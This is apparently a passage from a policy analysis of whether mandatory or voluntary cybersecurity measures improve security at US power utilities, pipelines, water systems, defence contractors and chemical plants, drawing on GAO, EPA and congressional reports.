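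Many utilities answered only the question about mandatory measures. Among investor-owned companies, 45 answered that question and 19 answered the one about voluntary measures. If the 19 were among the 45, the share that took the voluntary measures would be 4 of 45 (9%) if none of the 26 that didn't answer had taken them, and 30 of 45 (67%) if all of them had. Both figures are well below the 91% for mandatory measures, so missing answers can't explain the whole gap for investor-owned companies. They could for municipal and cooperative utilities, 21 of which didn't answer the voluntary question. If all 21 had taken the voluntary measures, the share would be 25 of 30, the same as for the mandatory ones. Among federal utilities, the gap could shrink to a single utility.

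The table also doesn't show partial effort. Markey and Waxman's staff wrote that most utilities that answered about voluntary measures against Stuxnet, Aurora and remote-access threats had taken none of them. Their own notes on Stuxnet don't support this. Across all three types of utility, ten of the 36 that answered reported taking no measures. Of the 19 investor-owned companies, six reported taking none, while seven reported taking "some", "several" or those that were "applicable". A company that had carried out every measure relevant to its equipment could therefore count as a failure.

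Self-reporting is a bigger problem for the mandatory column than for the voluntary one. A utility that tells Congress it broke a mandatory standard invites an investigation, while skipping a voluntary measure is only a business decision. We should therefore expect some companies to overstate their compliance with rules, and few to overstate their use of voluntary measures. Some answers also contained little information. Three utilities sent near-identical text for most of their replies, and the staff found 20 cases of companies drawing on letters from trade associations or NERC.

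Another answer in the same survey suggests that a legal requirement alone does not bring compliance to 80 or 90%. Markey's staff listed annual cybersecurity exercises as a requirement, but 25 of 36 investor-owned companies, 18 of 28 municipal or cooperative ones and one of 11 federal ones reported holding them at least once a year. Many of the rest gave no frequency, but 15 of the 75 respondents said they held exercises less often or not at all. Some of them may have owned no equipment covered by the requirement.

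The one federal utility that outsiders inspected in this period had serious security failings despite binding rules. The Tennessee Valley Authority, the country's largest public power company, had been subject to federal information security law since 2002. In May 2008, GAO auditors reported that almost all the workstations and servers they examined on its corporate network lacked important updates or had weak security settings. They also found live network sockets in places open to the public. The utility accepted the recommendations in GAO's public report and said it had been working on most of them before the auditors arrived. The legal duty alone had not prevented these failings, and the auditors found problems that a questionnaire might well have missed.

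Markey also had a policy aim. He had co-sponsored the GRID Act, which would have let FERC order utilities to protect the grid against known threats. The bill passed the House in 2010 but died in the Senate, and the 2013 report argued that it was still needed. That aim gave him and his staff a reason to ask for the contrast between mandatory and voluntary measures, and to put the percentages rather than the small counts in the summary. But the report includes the counts and notes, so readers can check its conclusions.

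The survey also contains weak evidence that requiring utilities to report on security measures, without requiring them to take the measures, may lead more of them to act. By 2013 there was still no mandatory standard on Aurora, but utilities had been sending NERC progress reports on it for more than two years. Seven of 13 investor-owned companies, three of eight municipal or cooperative ones and all five federal ones reported taking most or all of the Aurora measures. Together that is 15 of 26 (58%), compared with 13 of 36 (36%) for the voluntary Stuxnet measures. With so few answers, the difference could easily be chance, and NERC had by then also given utilities much better information about Aurora.

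### The vote on remote access

Utilities have a say in which measures become rules. Under the 2005 law, FERC can only tell NERC to produce a standard and then approve it or send it back; it can't write or amend one itself. NERC's teams of industry volunteers draft the text, and companies vote on it. At least 75% of the voting pool must take part, and two-thirds of the votes, weighted by industry sector, must be in favour. The first cybersecurity standards took about three years to write, and the fifth version took 43 months.

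Kelliher considered this process reasonable for the problems Congress had in mind, such as trees growing into power lines, but too slow to counter attackers. It also requires public discussion, so a proposal to fix a weakness reveals the weakness to attackers. Advisories are quick but voluntary. "We actually have to choose one or the other right now," he told the Homeland Security subcommittee.

In about 2010, NERC used its accelerated procedure for national security emergencies to propose turning 25 recommended measures on remote access, the weakness that made Aurora possible, into a mandatory standard. The industry voted down all 25. Some were later included in the fifth version of the standards, but according to Markey's staff, the vast majority were not. Utilities would have to follow that version from 2016 at the earliest, about six years after NERC first proposed the measures as urgent.

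The staff did not give the companies' reasons, which may have been good. A measure that suits a large control centre can be impractical at an unstaffed substation. But the vote matters for how we read the Stuxnet figures. If companies can reject proposed rules, they are likelier to accept measures they already take or can take cheaply, and to leave the costly ones voluntary. Compliance would then be higher with the mandatory measures than with the voluntary ones, even if making them mandatory changed no one's behaviour. The survey can't separate this from the effect of the rules, and no one made the cleaner comparison of compliance with the same measure before and after it became mandatory.

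Congress filled part of the gap in December 2015 with a law that lets the Secretary of Energy order emergency measures to protect the grid, but only after the president has declared a grid security emergency.

### Pipelines before and after Colonial

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) has been responsible for the security of American pipelines since soon after the September 2001 attacks. Although it could have issued binding orders, for almost two decades it relied on voluntary guidelines, which it published in 2011 and revised in 2018, and on security reviews that companies could decline.

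GAO examined this arrangement in December 2018 and found that TSA could say little about its results. TSA's pipeline security staff had at one point fallen to one person. For more than five years, TSA had not tracked whether companies acted on its reviewers' recommendations. The operators of at least 34 of the 100 pipeline systems that TSA considered most critical had identified no critical facilities, partly because the guidelines did not define the term clearly. As with Aurora, companies had to interpret general advice themselves, and many interpreted it as requiring nothing of them.

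Colonial Pipeline carries fuel 5,500 miles from Texas to New Jersey and supplied about 45% of the fuel used on the East Coast. On 7 May 2021 the company found that criminals had encrypted data on its business computers and were demanding a ransom. It shut down the whole pipeline because it feared the attack would spread to the control systems. The company paid the ransom, about $4.4 million, and restarted the pipeline on 12 May. Drivers emptied petrol stations across the south-east.

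Colonial's chief executive, Joseph Blount, told a Senate committee that June that the attackers had got in through an old remote-access account, which the company had not meant to keep in use and which required only a password. He said Colonial had spent more than $200 million on information technology in five years. But the company had also put off a voluntary security review offered by TSA, citing the pandemic and an office move. Nobody can know whether the reviewers would have found the account, but closing unused accounts is among the most basic security advice and costs almost nothing.

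TSA issued its first directive within three weeks of the attack. About 100 operators of critical pipelines had to report cyber incidents to CISA within 12 hours and name a coordinator who could be reached at any time. They also had 30 days to compare their practices with TSA's voluntary guidelines and report the gaps. Each company's gap report would make an excellent baseline, because it describes what the operator had done while the guidance was voluntary, and the operator was legally required to submit it. Outsiders could use these reports only if TSA published totals, and the data would still be self-reported.

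A second directive, in July 2021, required specific technical protections by fixed deadlines. Operators and their trade associations objected that TSA had written the rules for office computers and that some requirements could interrupt the flow of fuel or gas.

TSA rewrote the second directive a year later, in July 2022, after consulting the industry, and the new version set outcomes instead of methods. Operators had to separate their networks so that the pipeline could keep running if someone broke into the office systems. Colonial had not trusted its own network to keep the pipeline running in that situation. Operators also had to control access to critical systems, monitor those systems for intruders, and prioritize updates by risk. Each company had to write a plan for meeting these requirements, get TSA's approval, and test every year whether the plan was working.

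In 2007 each utility decided for itself what the Aurora advisory meant, and the regulator learned what they had decided only through interviews lasting six to eight hours each. The outcomes required by the 2022 directive can be just as general, but an operator must put its interpretation in writing. TSA can reject that interpretation before approving the plan, and can then inspect the company against the plan. This approach should suit operators whose equipment varies a great deal, but it depends on TSA having enough qualified staff to read the plans critically, and in 2018 it did not have many.

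Companies certainly took some steps because of the directives, such as naming a coordinator, but the directives' wider effect on security is hard to separate from that of the Colonial attack. Counts of compliant companies from 2021 and 2023 would also not be comparable, because the directives changed from prescribing measures to requiring outcomes.

TSA's directives are temporary and lapse unless it renews them. In November 2024 it proposed a permanent rule built on the outcome-based version of the directives. TSA estimated that the rule would cover about 115 of more than 2,000 pipeline systems, along with the larger railways and transit agencies, and would cost around $2.1 billion over ten years. Smaller pipelines would still have only the voluntary guidelines. If TSA collected the same information from operators just above and just below the threshold, researchers could compare similar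 companies facing the same threats with and without the rule.

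## What has voluntary guidance achieved in water systems?

General security advice has had little measurable effect on American water systems. Advice to individual utilities about their own equipment has worked better. Almost all measures that would protect pumps and tanks are still voluntary. In 2023, EPA tried to change this by using state inspectors, but it gave up seven months later.

### Why security comes last in the budget

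According to GAO's *EPA Urgently Needs a Strategy to Address Cybersecurity Risks* (2024), the United States has about 153,000 public drinking water systems and 16,500 public wastewater systems. Many of the drinking water systems are campgrounds or schools with their own supply. About 50,000 are community systems, which supply the same residents all year, and four fifths of these serve fewer than 3,300 people. Together, these small systems supply about 8% of the population.

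Sector officials told GAO that automation was essential in areas where one operator runs several small systems that are far apart. Small and medium-sized utilities generally have no cybersecurity staff, so they pay contractors or depend on operators with little or no cybersecurity training.

Water utilities also have many legal duties unrelated to security. A small town may have to replace its lead pipes and remove PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals, from its water, using money from residents who may struggle to pay higher bills. Government and industry officials told GAO that cybersecurity gets little or no investment because it is voluntary and competes with these regulated priorities. If they are right, a manager can agree with every CISA alert and still spend the year's money on lead pipes. GAO also heard that some operators think their utility is too small or remote for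 anyone to attack.

### The law that requires a document

America's Water Infrastructure Act of 2018 applies to the community water systems that serve more than 3,300 people, of which there are a little over 10,000. Each must assess its risks from natural hazards and "malevolent acts", which include cyberattacks, and the assessment must cover its electronic and automated systems. It must then write an emergency response plan, certify to EPA that both documents are complete, and review them every five years. Wastewater plants and smaller drinking water systems have no such duty.

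Utilities don't have to send the documents to EPA, and neither EPA nor the states have to review or approve them. The law also doesn't require a utility to carry out its plan. A manager could write in the assessment that a pump controller is reachable from the internet and still has its factory password, truthfully certify the assessment, and leave the controller as it is.

Even so, about a fifth of the utilities missed the first deadline. EPA's internal auditors counted them in the EPA Office of Inspector General's *The EPA Met 2018 Water Security Requirements but Needs to Improve Oversight* (2022):

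| People served by each system | Systems covered | Missed the risk assessment deadline | People they served |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 or more | 547 | 47 (8.6%) | 20.7 million |
| 50,000 to 99,999 | 619 | 49 (7.9%) | 3.5 million |
| 3,301 to 49,999 | 8,984 | 1,878 (20.9%) | 15.9 million |
| All | 10,150 | 1,974 (19.4%) | 40.0 million |

The auditors stressed that 95% of the late systems were small, but small systems made up 89% of those covered, so most late systems would have been small even if size made no difference. The 47 large systems that were late served more than half of the people who relied on late systems.

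By the end of 2021, every system serving 50,000 people or more had certified its assessment, while 1,029 small systems had not. Three of the five EPA regional offices that the auditors interviewed had sent formal orders to larger systems that were late. The other two offered only informal help, and the larger systems in their regions still certified, so the orders can't have been essential, though they may have sped up certification. Larger systems also had more money for contractors, and their deadlines had passed at least a year earlier, compared with six months for the small systems.

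Small systems that missed the deadline averaged 7.8 violations of drinking water rules between 2015 and 2021, compared with 6.0 for those that met it. They also tended to serve poorer communities. Some managers hadn't heard of the law, and others lacked the money or expertise to do an assessment. Congress had created a grant programme to help, but never funded it. The same shortages would presumably hold back a utility that wanted to follow voluntary advice, so the absence of a penalty can't fully explain why few small systems follow guidance.

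EPA did not evaluate the first assessments, so their quality is unknown. Many probably understated the danger of cyberattacks. In August 2019 EPA published estimates of how likely various attacks were, for utilities to use in their assessments, and in February 2021 it raised the estimates for cyberattacks. By then the deadlines for all systems serving 50,000 people or more had passed, and the law did not require them to redo their assessments before the next five-year review. The auditors recommended that EPA review assessments and plans to identify improvements, but EPA disagreed.

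### Certified, inspected and scanned

EPA started looking at the documents during inspections. Its enforcement alert, *Drinking Water Systems to Address Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities* (2024), reported violations at over 70% of inspected systems but did not give the number inspected or explain how EPA chose them. Some documents lacked required sections, and others did not assess the system's resilience or set out ways to improve its cybersecurity.

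The inspection findings can be consistent with 81% of utilities having certified on time, because a utility certifies that its documents are complete, while an inspector reads them. If the inspected systems were typical, most certificates would cover incomplete documents.

EPA inspectors also found problems beyond paperwork. At some utilities all staff shared one login, and others had not cut off former employees' access. The danger was already well known by then. In 2019 a former employee of a Kansas water district used a login the district had not cancelled to tamper remotely with its cleaning and disinfecting processes. He pleaded guilty in 2021.

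Knowingly signing a false certificate is a crime, and EPA had taken more than 100 enforcement actions over the 2018 law's requirements by May 2024. That is about one for every hundred covered systems over four years, a risk too low to frighten a manager who considered it.

The EPA Office of Inspector General also arranged a scan of the public-facing networks of 1,062 drinking water systems, nearly all of those that serve at least 50,000 people. The scan did not try to break in. According to the office's report, *Cybersecurity Concerns Related to Drinking Water Systems* (2024), 97 systems (9%) had critical or high-risk weaknesses in October 2024. Another 211 (20%) had medium- or low-risk weaknesses, in the form of portals visible from outside.

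Every system in this group had certified its risk assessment by the end of 2021. Nearly three years later, the scan found a weakness in 29% of the systems it covered. The utilities may have known about these weaknesses and accepted them, which the law allows. Some findings may also have nothing to do with pumps, because the scoring included email security and general computer maintenance. But the scan may have missed controllers behind suppliers' modems. Without a similar scan from before 2018, the results can't show whether the law improved anything.

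### The attempt to use state inspectors

In March 2023 EPA told the states to include cybersecurity in their sanitary surveys. These periodic inspections check whether a drinking water system's facilities, equipment, operation and maintenance are good enough to produce safe water. Since controllers now run much of the equipment, EPA reasoned that existing rules already covered their security. It set out this interpretation in a memorandum and did not write a new regulation.

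The plan had practical advantages because sanitary surveys also cover systems that serve fewer than 3,300 people, which the 2018 law leaves out, and state inspectors already visit them. EPA could also show that it had tried voluntary measures first. In 2014 it concluded that it had the legal power to set cybersecurity requirements for both drinking water and wastewater, but it chose not to and said it could reconsider if utilities did not widely adopt key practices.

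Several states, led by Missouri, asked a federal appeals court in April 2023 to overturn the memorandum. They argued that EPA had exceeded its authority by reading a cybersecurity duty into the survey rules. The American Water Works Association and the National Rural Water Association, which represent utilities, joined the case and said the memorandum put new administrative and financial burdens on their members. The associations also argued that state drinking water inspectors lacked the expertise to judge cybersecurity.

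The court suspended the memorandum in July, and EPA withdrew it on 11 October 2023, before the judges had decided the case. EPA encouraged states to continue the reviews voluntarily.

The opponents' strongest argument was about procedure. An agency normally proposes a new requirement as a regulation and takes comments, but utilities had no such chance to argue about cost or practicality. In March 2024 EPA officials took a more cautious position than the memorandum had, telling GAO that the agency had no express authority to issue cybersecurity requirements but that they still believed it could do so through a formal rulemaking.

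The strength of the objection about inspectors depends on what they would have had to check. Someone trained to examine wells and chlorine equipment can't easily judge whether an office network is properly separated from a treatment plant, but can ask whether anyone has changed a controller's password or whether former employees can still log in. EPA's checklist for utilities has about 30 items, including these two. A shorter list might have addressed much of the objection and reduced much of the cost, though it would not have resolved the legal argument.

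In 2015 GAO recommended that EPA develop measures of the sector's cybersecurity progress. EPA officials said in December 2023 that they had no workable way to get the data, because the associations and utilities opposed even voluntary collection. Utilities have some reason to be wary, since EPA officials warned that documents the agency holds could become public under freedom of information law. Without the data, neither side can show whether the voluntary approach the associations defended is working.

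### The Unitronics attacks

About six weeks after EPA withdrew the memorandum, attackers linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard broke into controllers made by the Israeli company Unitronics at water systems in several US states. The attackers needed little skill because they could reach the controllers over the internet and get in with default passwords. Staff at one Pennsylvania water authority shut off the pumps that used the compromised controllers, then ran the pumps by hand, and customers did not lose water.

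By the time of the attacks, changing default passwords had been one of CISA's performance goals for more than a year, and it costs almost nothing. The attacks are therefore a fairly clear example of advice that failed for reasons other than money. More likely, the utilities lacked expertise, or a supplier had set up the equipment and left. The attacks don't show how common the failure was, because nobody reports the utilities that had changed their passwords and weren't attacked.

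The government responded with more advice. CISA, the FBI and other agencies issued an advisory on the controllers in December 2023. In February 2024, CISA, EPA and the FBI published a list of top actions for water systems, which again included changing default passwords. In May 2024, EPA reported that its inspectors were still finding unchanged default passwords. CISA repeated the recommendation in July 2026, during that year's attacks on water systems.

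State inspectors using the checklist might have found some of the Unitronics controllers, but not in time. States would have needed years to visit every system, and the court suspended the memorandum after only about four months.

### Help for individual utilities

The most encouraging figure for the voluntary approach comes from EPA's programme of free assessments. GAO's *Agencies Need to Assess Adoption of Cybersecurity Guidance* (2022) reports that the 146 utilities that had an initial assessment and two follow-ups went from having 38% of the recommended activities in place to 50%. EPA's figure of about 32% expresses this rise of 12 percentage points as a proportion of the starting level.

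Utilities reported these activities themselves, and some may have learned from the first assessment that things they already did counted. The 146 were also the ones that stayed to the end, out of 264 eligible. If the other 118 had started at the same level and changed nothing, the average gain across all 264 would have been less than seven points. Still, a utility that went from 38% to 50% probably made some changes, and a programme that reaches even half the utilities offered it would be useful if EPA could offer it widely.

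Voluntary guidance has reached few water systems so far. By March 2024, an EPA contractor had assessed 191 systems under a newer version of the scheme, about 0.3% of the country's community drinking water and public wastewater systems. People from more than 3,000 systems, still under 5%, had attended EPA training since late 2021. Between October 2022 and February 2024, only 24 water systems used EPA's online form to ask for cybersecurity help.

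EPA has had more success when it contacted utilities first. In October 2024, Censys found water system control screens on the internet. EPA contacted their owners, and all but a few had secured them by the following May. EPA continued this kind of work in 2025. The trade magazine WaterWorld's *EPA addresses hundreds of cybersecurity vulnerabilities at U.S. water systems in 2025* (2026) reports that the agency identified weaknesses at 277 water systems that year and worked with the utilities to eliminate a total of 350 weaknesses. These are EPA's own numbers, and without the total number of weaknesses it found, we can't calculate a success rate to compare with the Censys result.

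In 2022, EPA's inspector general found that the agency did not have accurate, complete contact details for every system covered by the 2018 law, which it needs to warn utilities. EPA had not made this a priority because state agencies handle most of the contact with water systems. EPA had also hoped to use state inspectors in 2023.

Money has also been available, but nobody can say how much of it went to security. The 2021 infrastructure law put $11.71 billion of general funding into the programme through which states finance drinking water projects, mostly by lending to utilities. In March 2022 EPA urged states to use the extra money to make systems more resilient to all threats. Control systems, fences and cybersecurity assessments qualify for the funding.

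Auditors then searched the states' spending plans and EPA's project database for words indicating such work. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Use of Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act Funds* (2026) reports that some plans described security projects, but the database entries generally did not. Because EPA does not require states to record the amounts, the auditors could not tell how much of the $3.8 billion allocated in fiscal years 2022 and 2023 was meant for resilience. States may have ignored EPA's request, or they may have described the projects in other words.

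This money weakens the utilities' argument about cost but doesn't refute it. Utilities have to repay loans from the same water bills, and security projects have to compete with pipes and treatment plants for a place on the state's list. EPA also asked Congress for $25 million in each of the fiscal years 2023, 2024 and 2025 for direct cybersecurity grants to utilities, but had received none of it by August 2024. A year later the agency announced just over $9 million for both cybersecurity and extreme weather, but the money was for midsize and large systems, not the small ones that had struggled most with the 2018 law.

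### Where the rules stood in late 2026

In January 2025 EPA published a sector-wide risk assessment and a plan for managing the risks, as GAO had recommended. In *Actions Needed to Address Persistent Cybersecurity Threats*, Hinchman (2026), who directs GAO's work on cybersecurity, told a House subcommittee in May 2026 that the effort was still voluntary and its effect on the sector's security was yet to be determined. Hinchman also said that EPA intended to develop measurable goals with the industry. The data for those goals may again come from utilities that volunteer it.

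In 2014 EPA thought its authority was sufficient, but by 2026 it had told GAO that wastewater plants and small drinking water systems did not have to assess their cybersecurity risks, and that federal water law significantly limited its ability to require it. If EPA is right, extending even the 2018 law's paperwork requirements to the rest of the sector would probably need an act of Congress.

Free help may also shrink. For fiscal year 2027, the Department of Homeland Security requested 42% less than the previous year for infrastructure assessments and related security work, and about 65% less for the part of CISA that works with operators and other agencies. Hinchman warned that such cuts may limit the support utilities receive for the voluntary measures that EPA's plan relies on. He spoke a month after the advisory on Iranian attacks and two months before the attacks that locked operators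 out of their controllers.

Some states have acted on water cybersecurity without waiting for the federal government. In October 2023 the association of state drinking water regulators asked its members what they were doing about cybersecurity, and 25 replied. About a third had no programme but were considering one, while others shared information or encouraged utilities to assess themselves. GAO separately interviewed officials in five states, two of which had set requirements or were developing them. In July 2025, New York agencies proposed binding rules for water and wastewater systems, including incident reporting and, for larger systems, network monitoring. The proposal also included a $2.5 million grant fund.

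State rules could provide the comparison that the federal record lacks. Utilities of similar size on either side of New York's border face the same attackers and use much of the same equipment. Scans of both groups before and after the rules take effect would be better evidence of a mandate's value than any of the national figures. A study would have to allow for any additional help and publicity that New York utilities may have received at the same time.

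The disagreement in Congress is partly about who should write the rules. The American Water Works Association, which helped defeat EPA's memorandum, supports a bill that Representative Rick Crawford of Arkansas introduced in 2024 and again in 2025. The bill would create an industry-led body to draft cybersecurity standards for EPA's approval, much as NERC does for the power grid under FERC. The two Senate Democrats who introduced a bill in August 2026 also want binding standards.

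NERC's record suggests that requirements under Crawford's model would probably be practical, because the people who run the equipment would write them. But utilities could also reject protections they need. Power companies voted down NERC's urgent proposals on remote access, and attackers reached the water systems in 2023 through unprotected remote access.

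## What makes manufacturers and chemical plants adopt security measures?

Most American factories face even fewer security rules than water utilities do, so the pressure to improve comes mainly from customers, insurers and trade associations. Their written requirements can be strict, but they change practice much less when suppliers certify their own compliance, as a decade of defence contracting shows. By contrast, about 3,200 chemical plants were under a federal security mandate until July 2023, and nobody has published data showing whether their security has declined since.

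Customers have a commercial reason to care about their suppliers' computer security. In March 2022 Toyota stopped all 14 of its Japanese plants for a day because a cyberattack had hit one parts maker. A car company can set security conditions in its contracts, even though it can't inspect the networks of thousands of suppliers.

### How a buyer uses IEC 62443

Such conditions usually come from IEC 62443, a family of security standards for industrial control systems. The International Electrotechnical Commission publishes them with the International Society of Automation. The standards give separate duties to the plant's owner, the integrator that designs and installs the control system, and the component manufacturers.

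The owner first divides the plant into zones, which are groups of equipment with similar security needs, and lists the connections between them. It then sets a target security level for each zone. Level 1 protects against accidents and casual misuse, and level 2 against a deliberate attacker with simple tools. Level 3 protects against an attacker who knows control systems and has moderate resources, and level 4 against one with extensive resources, such as a state. The owner of a fertiliser plant might choose level 3 for the controllers on its ammonia reactor and level 1 for its bagging line.

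The integrator then chooses components capable of the target level and connects them. Somebody also has to check what level the finished zone achieves. A controller that supports individual accounts may be capable of level 2, but the zone will fall short if the integrator leaves the same password on every device.

A buyer makes parts of IEC 62443 binding by putting them in the purchase contract. A useful clause names the part of the standard and the level required, and makes the final payment depend on a test at the plant. The contract can also require the integrator to follow part 2-4, which covers companies that install and maintain control systems. It also needs to specify who watches for intruders and who installs updates after the integrator has left. A clause that only requires the supplier to "comply with IEC 62443" leaves out all of these details.

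### What integrators find in their contracts

Few buyers in Croatia seem to write such clauses. *Cybersecurity Practices in Industrial Automation and Control Systems* (Katulić, Sumina and colleagues, 2026) draws on three focus groups with 11 directors, engineers and security specialists from four Croatian integrators, whose clients were in energy, chemicals and pharmaceuticals, and food and drink.

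All three groups said plant owners had little or no awareness of cybersecurity. Protection is easiest to plan and budget for in new plants, but even there, one participant said, "so far, we have not had such requirements in contracts". Owners thought attackers had more attractive targets, and many were waiting to see who would act first.

The exceptions were mostly large or foreign clients. Some large companies had run cybersecurity programmes for four or five years but were only now setting concrete requirements for suppliers. Some foreign clients recorded integrators' screens during maintenance and limited their connection time, which participants thought might slow an urgent repair.

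An integrator has little reason to add protection that customers haven't ordered, because it must either absorb the cost or quote a higher price than its competitors. Maintenance contracts usually left responsibility with the owner and did not define who should detect or handle an attack. After an incident, integrators typically restored the system from a backup without looking for the cause. One owner hid the cost of replacing equipment infected with ransomware by recording it as the installation of 100 metres of cable. Katulić and colleagues concluded that the duties in part 2-4 rarely appear in maintenance contracts, and proposed that regulators and industry associations write model clauses.

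The integrators disagreed about whether law would make owners invest in security. NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive for important sectors, brings fines and makes individuals responsible for incidents. In about half of the answers, integrators predicted that it would lead owners to invest, mostly for fear of the fines, and in about half, that owners would do the minimum. One participant recalled an owner whose plant had failed earlier safety reviews and who kept looking for a company that would declare it compliant. Owners could look for a lenient security assessor in the same way.

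Eleven people from four firms are too few to show how common any of this is. Integrators may also prefer to blame owners for poor security. But they work inside many plants, and they know what their contracts contain.

### Defence suppliers that vouched for themselves

American defence suppliers have long worked under the kind of contract clause that the Croatian integrators seldom saw. Since October 2016, all Pentagon contracts have had to include a clause on protecting sensitive information, according to the Defense Department's Office of Inspector General. A supplier that holds "controlled unclassified information", such as the drawings for an aircraft part, must follow NIST's Special Publication 800-171, a list of 110 requirements on subjects such as user access, incident response and the handling of storage media.

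The clause had two weaknesses. Contractors could comply by writing a plan to meet the requirements instead of meeting them, and the government relied largely on contractors' own reports for eight years, according to *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS.

The Pentagon asked contractors to score themselves under a method it published in 2020. The score starts at 110 and falls by one, three or five points for each unmet requirement, so it can drop to −203. DoD (2020) assigned these scores a "Low" confidence level because the contractors had generated them. A higher confidence level required an assessment by the department's own staff.

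Auditors who compared contractors' claims with their practices found serious gaps. For a 2019 report, the DoD Office of Inspector General selected 26 of the 12,075 contractors with contracts worth at least $1 million and tested the security controls of nine. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that the contractors had not implemented the requirements consistently. In 2022 the inspector general reviewed ten research contractors and, according to CSIS, found all ten in violation.

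Neither group was a random sample, and "in violation" is a harsh measure when there are 110 requirements. A contractor with an independent 99% chance of meeting each requirement would have only a 33% chance of meeting them all. The share of requirements met is more informative. Cybersecurity Ventures' *Reality Check*, which reported a vendor's assessments from the early years of the clause, put the average at 39%, and at nearly 60% for large companies. These contractors knew about the clause and wanted to follow it, so the average for all contractors was probably lower. In a separate industry survey, fewer than 60% of respondents had read the clause.

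The score a company reports can be far from the truth. MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor, reported 104 points in January 2021. In July 2022 a consultant told the company that its real score was −142, but it did not correct the report until June 2023, after receiving a subpoena. In 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle a whistleblower's case under the False Claims Act, which penalises companies that knowingly mislead the government to get paid. In June 2026 an Alabama contractor agreed to pay $507,144 in another cybersecurity case, according to the compliance firm RSI Security. Few companies face such cases, partly because it usually takes an insider to reveal that a score is false.

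### Certification and the pause of July 2026

The Pentagon's remedy was the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which it established in 2020 and simplified in 2024 after complaints about cost and complexity. CMMC mainly made many suppliers prove that they had taken the security measures already in their contracts, and it added no new measures for most suppliers.

At level 1, contractors assess themselves every year against 15 basic requirements. Level 2 covers the 110 requirements, and a supplier holding defence-related information would need an assessment by an accredited outside firm every three years. Level 3 adds 24 requirements for the most critical information, and government assessors carry out the assessments. Self-assessments under the new scheme began on 10 November 2025, and outside assessments were due to follow a year later.

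Few people were qualified to do the assessments. GAO reported that by December 2025 the scheme had 92 authorised assessment firms and 633 certified assessors, of whom 290 could lead an assessment. The Pentagon had estimated that about 76,600 companies would need an outside assessment, so each of the 290 would have had to lead about 264 every three years, or 88 a year. GAO found that the department had no documented plan for a shortage of assessors. Officials said they could waive the requirement, but GAO warned that frequent waivers would undermine the programme's purpose.

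On 13 July 2026, the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, suspended the outside assessments, mainly because of the burden on small businesses. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026), it also told contracting officers to remove them from existing contracts and current calls for bids. Lopez's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* (2026) reports that the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said the change would not weaken the focus on cybersecurity.

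The argument about burden mixes the cost of being assessed with the cost of meeting the security requirements. The Pentagon estimated that a first outside assessment would cost a small company about $102,000, including roughly $31,000 for the assessment firm. The Small Business Administration's estimate of up to $594,000 covers total costs, which can include new systems, staff and repairs to a deficient network. But suppliers with sensitive information had been obliged to meet the 110 requirements since 2017, so some of those who count the cost of meeting them as a cost of certification had probably not done the required work.

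Contractors' comments to the Pentagon are consistent with this interpretation. Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause*, a security vendor's summary of press reports, describes internal Pentagon notes on 997 responses, 509 of them from the defence industry. Respondents often complained about software licences, specialised systems, paperwork and uncertainty over which information they had to protect, and some objected to assessors' fees. Licences are a recurring expense, so complaining about them doesn't prove that a company was out of compliance.

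By late October 2026 the Pentagon had made no final decision. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that a task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps. According to Hive Systems, these included clearer instructions for assessors, credit for work done under other security frameworks, and a narrower restart of outside assessments. For now, contractors assess themselves against the 110 requirements every three years and affirm each year that they still comply. The government checks a selected few of them.

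The prospect of certification may have changed behaviour before the pause. In a study by the compliance firm CyberSheath, contractors' self-assessed scores reached a record high in 2026, but confidence in their accuracy fell by 24 percentage points, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate*. Preparing for an outside assessment may have made companies examine their own evidence more closely, or they may have knowingly inflated their scores to win contracts.

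Outside assessments also caught problems that preparation had missed. In one study, 63% of contractors that had already been assessed said they passed on the first attempt, according to the news site MeriTalk. The other 37% presumably did not, even though 97% of the group had used outside help to prepare. Companies that volunteer early are likely to be among the best prepared, so the failure rate would probably have been higher among the rest.

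The Pentagon could now properly measure how accurate self-attestation is by randomly choosing contractors for its government-led checks and comparing each company's own score with an assessor's.

Under the scheme, customers did readily pass security requirements on to their suppliers. Some prime contractors demanded level 2 from small subcontractors that had no access to sensitive information, because the contractors might need to share some later. CSIS compared this to buying insurance. A small machine shop may therefore have faced a stricter requirement from its customer than the government intended.

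But the condition protects drawings more than machines. According to Hive Systems' *Update on the CMMC Pause*, assessors treat OT as a "Specialized Asset" and look for substitutes such as physical security and separate networks, because the equipment can't meet all 110 requirements. A supplier could therefore be certified even though its production line was examined less strictly than its office. The Pentagon is considering OT resilience in its review, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026).

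### What insurers ask

Insurers could put similar pressure on factories that have no defence contracts. A company applying for cyber insurance has to answer written questions about its security, typically including whether remote users need a second proof of identity and whether the company keeps backups offline. The insurer can charge more or refuse cover if it doesn't like the answers.

There is little evidence that cyber insurance improves security. Jamie MacColl, Jason Nurse and James Sullivan concluded in a 2021 study for RUSI, a British defence think tank, that it had not yet improved security as hoped. That conclusion may be out of date, because insurers have since asked customers harder questions about their security after heavy losses from ransomware.

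Insurance forms also rely on self-attestation. International Control Services, an Illinois electronics manufacturer, told the insurer Travelers that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. After a ransomware attack in May 2022, Travelers investigated and alleged that the measure protected only the company's firewall. It asked a court to cancel the policy, and the manufacturer agreed. Cases like this may make other companies answer more carefully, but the insurer discovered the problem only after the attack.

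No published data appear to show whether insurers' conditions change OT practice. Insurers keep application forms and claims confidential, and their usual questions concern office systems. Many cyber policies also exclude physical damage, which gives the insurer less reason to ask about a press or a boiler than about customer records. An insurer could learn more by scanning its clients' internet addresses for exposed controllers before and after imposing a condition.

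### Chemical plants after the mandate lapsed

Starting in 2007, chemical plants faced mandatory federal security rules, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS). A site holding more than a set amount of any of about 300 dangerous chemicals had to report its holdings to the Department of Homeland Security. The department sorted the riskiest sites into four tiers and required each site to write a security plan that met 18 performance standards, including one on cybersecurity. Inspectors checked each site against its plan, and the department could fine a company or order it to stop operating.

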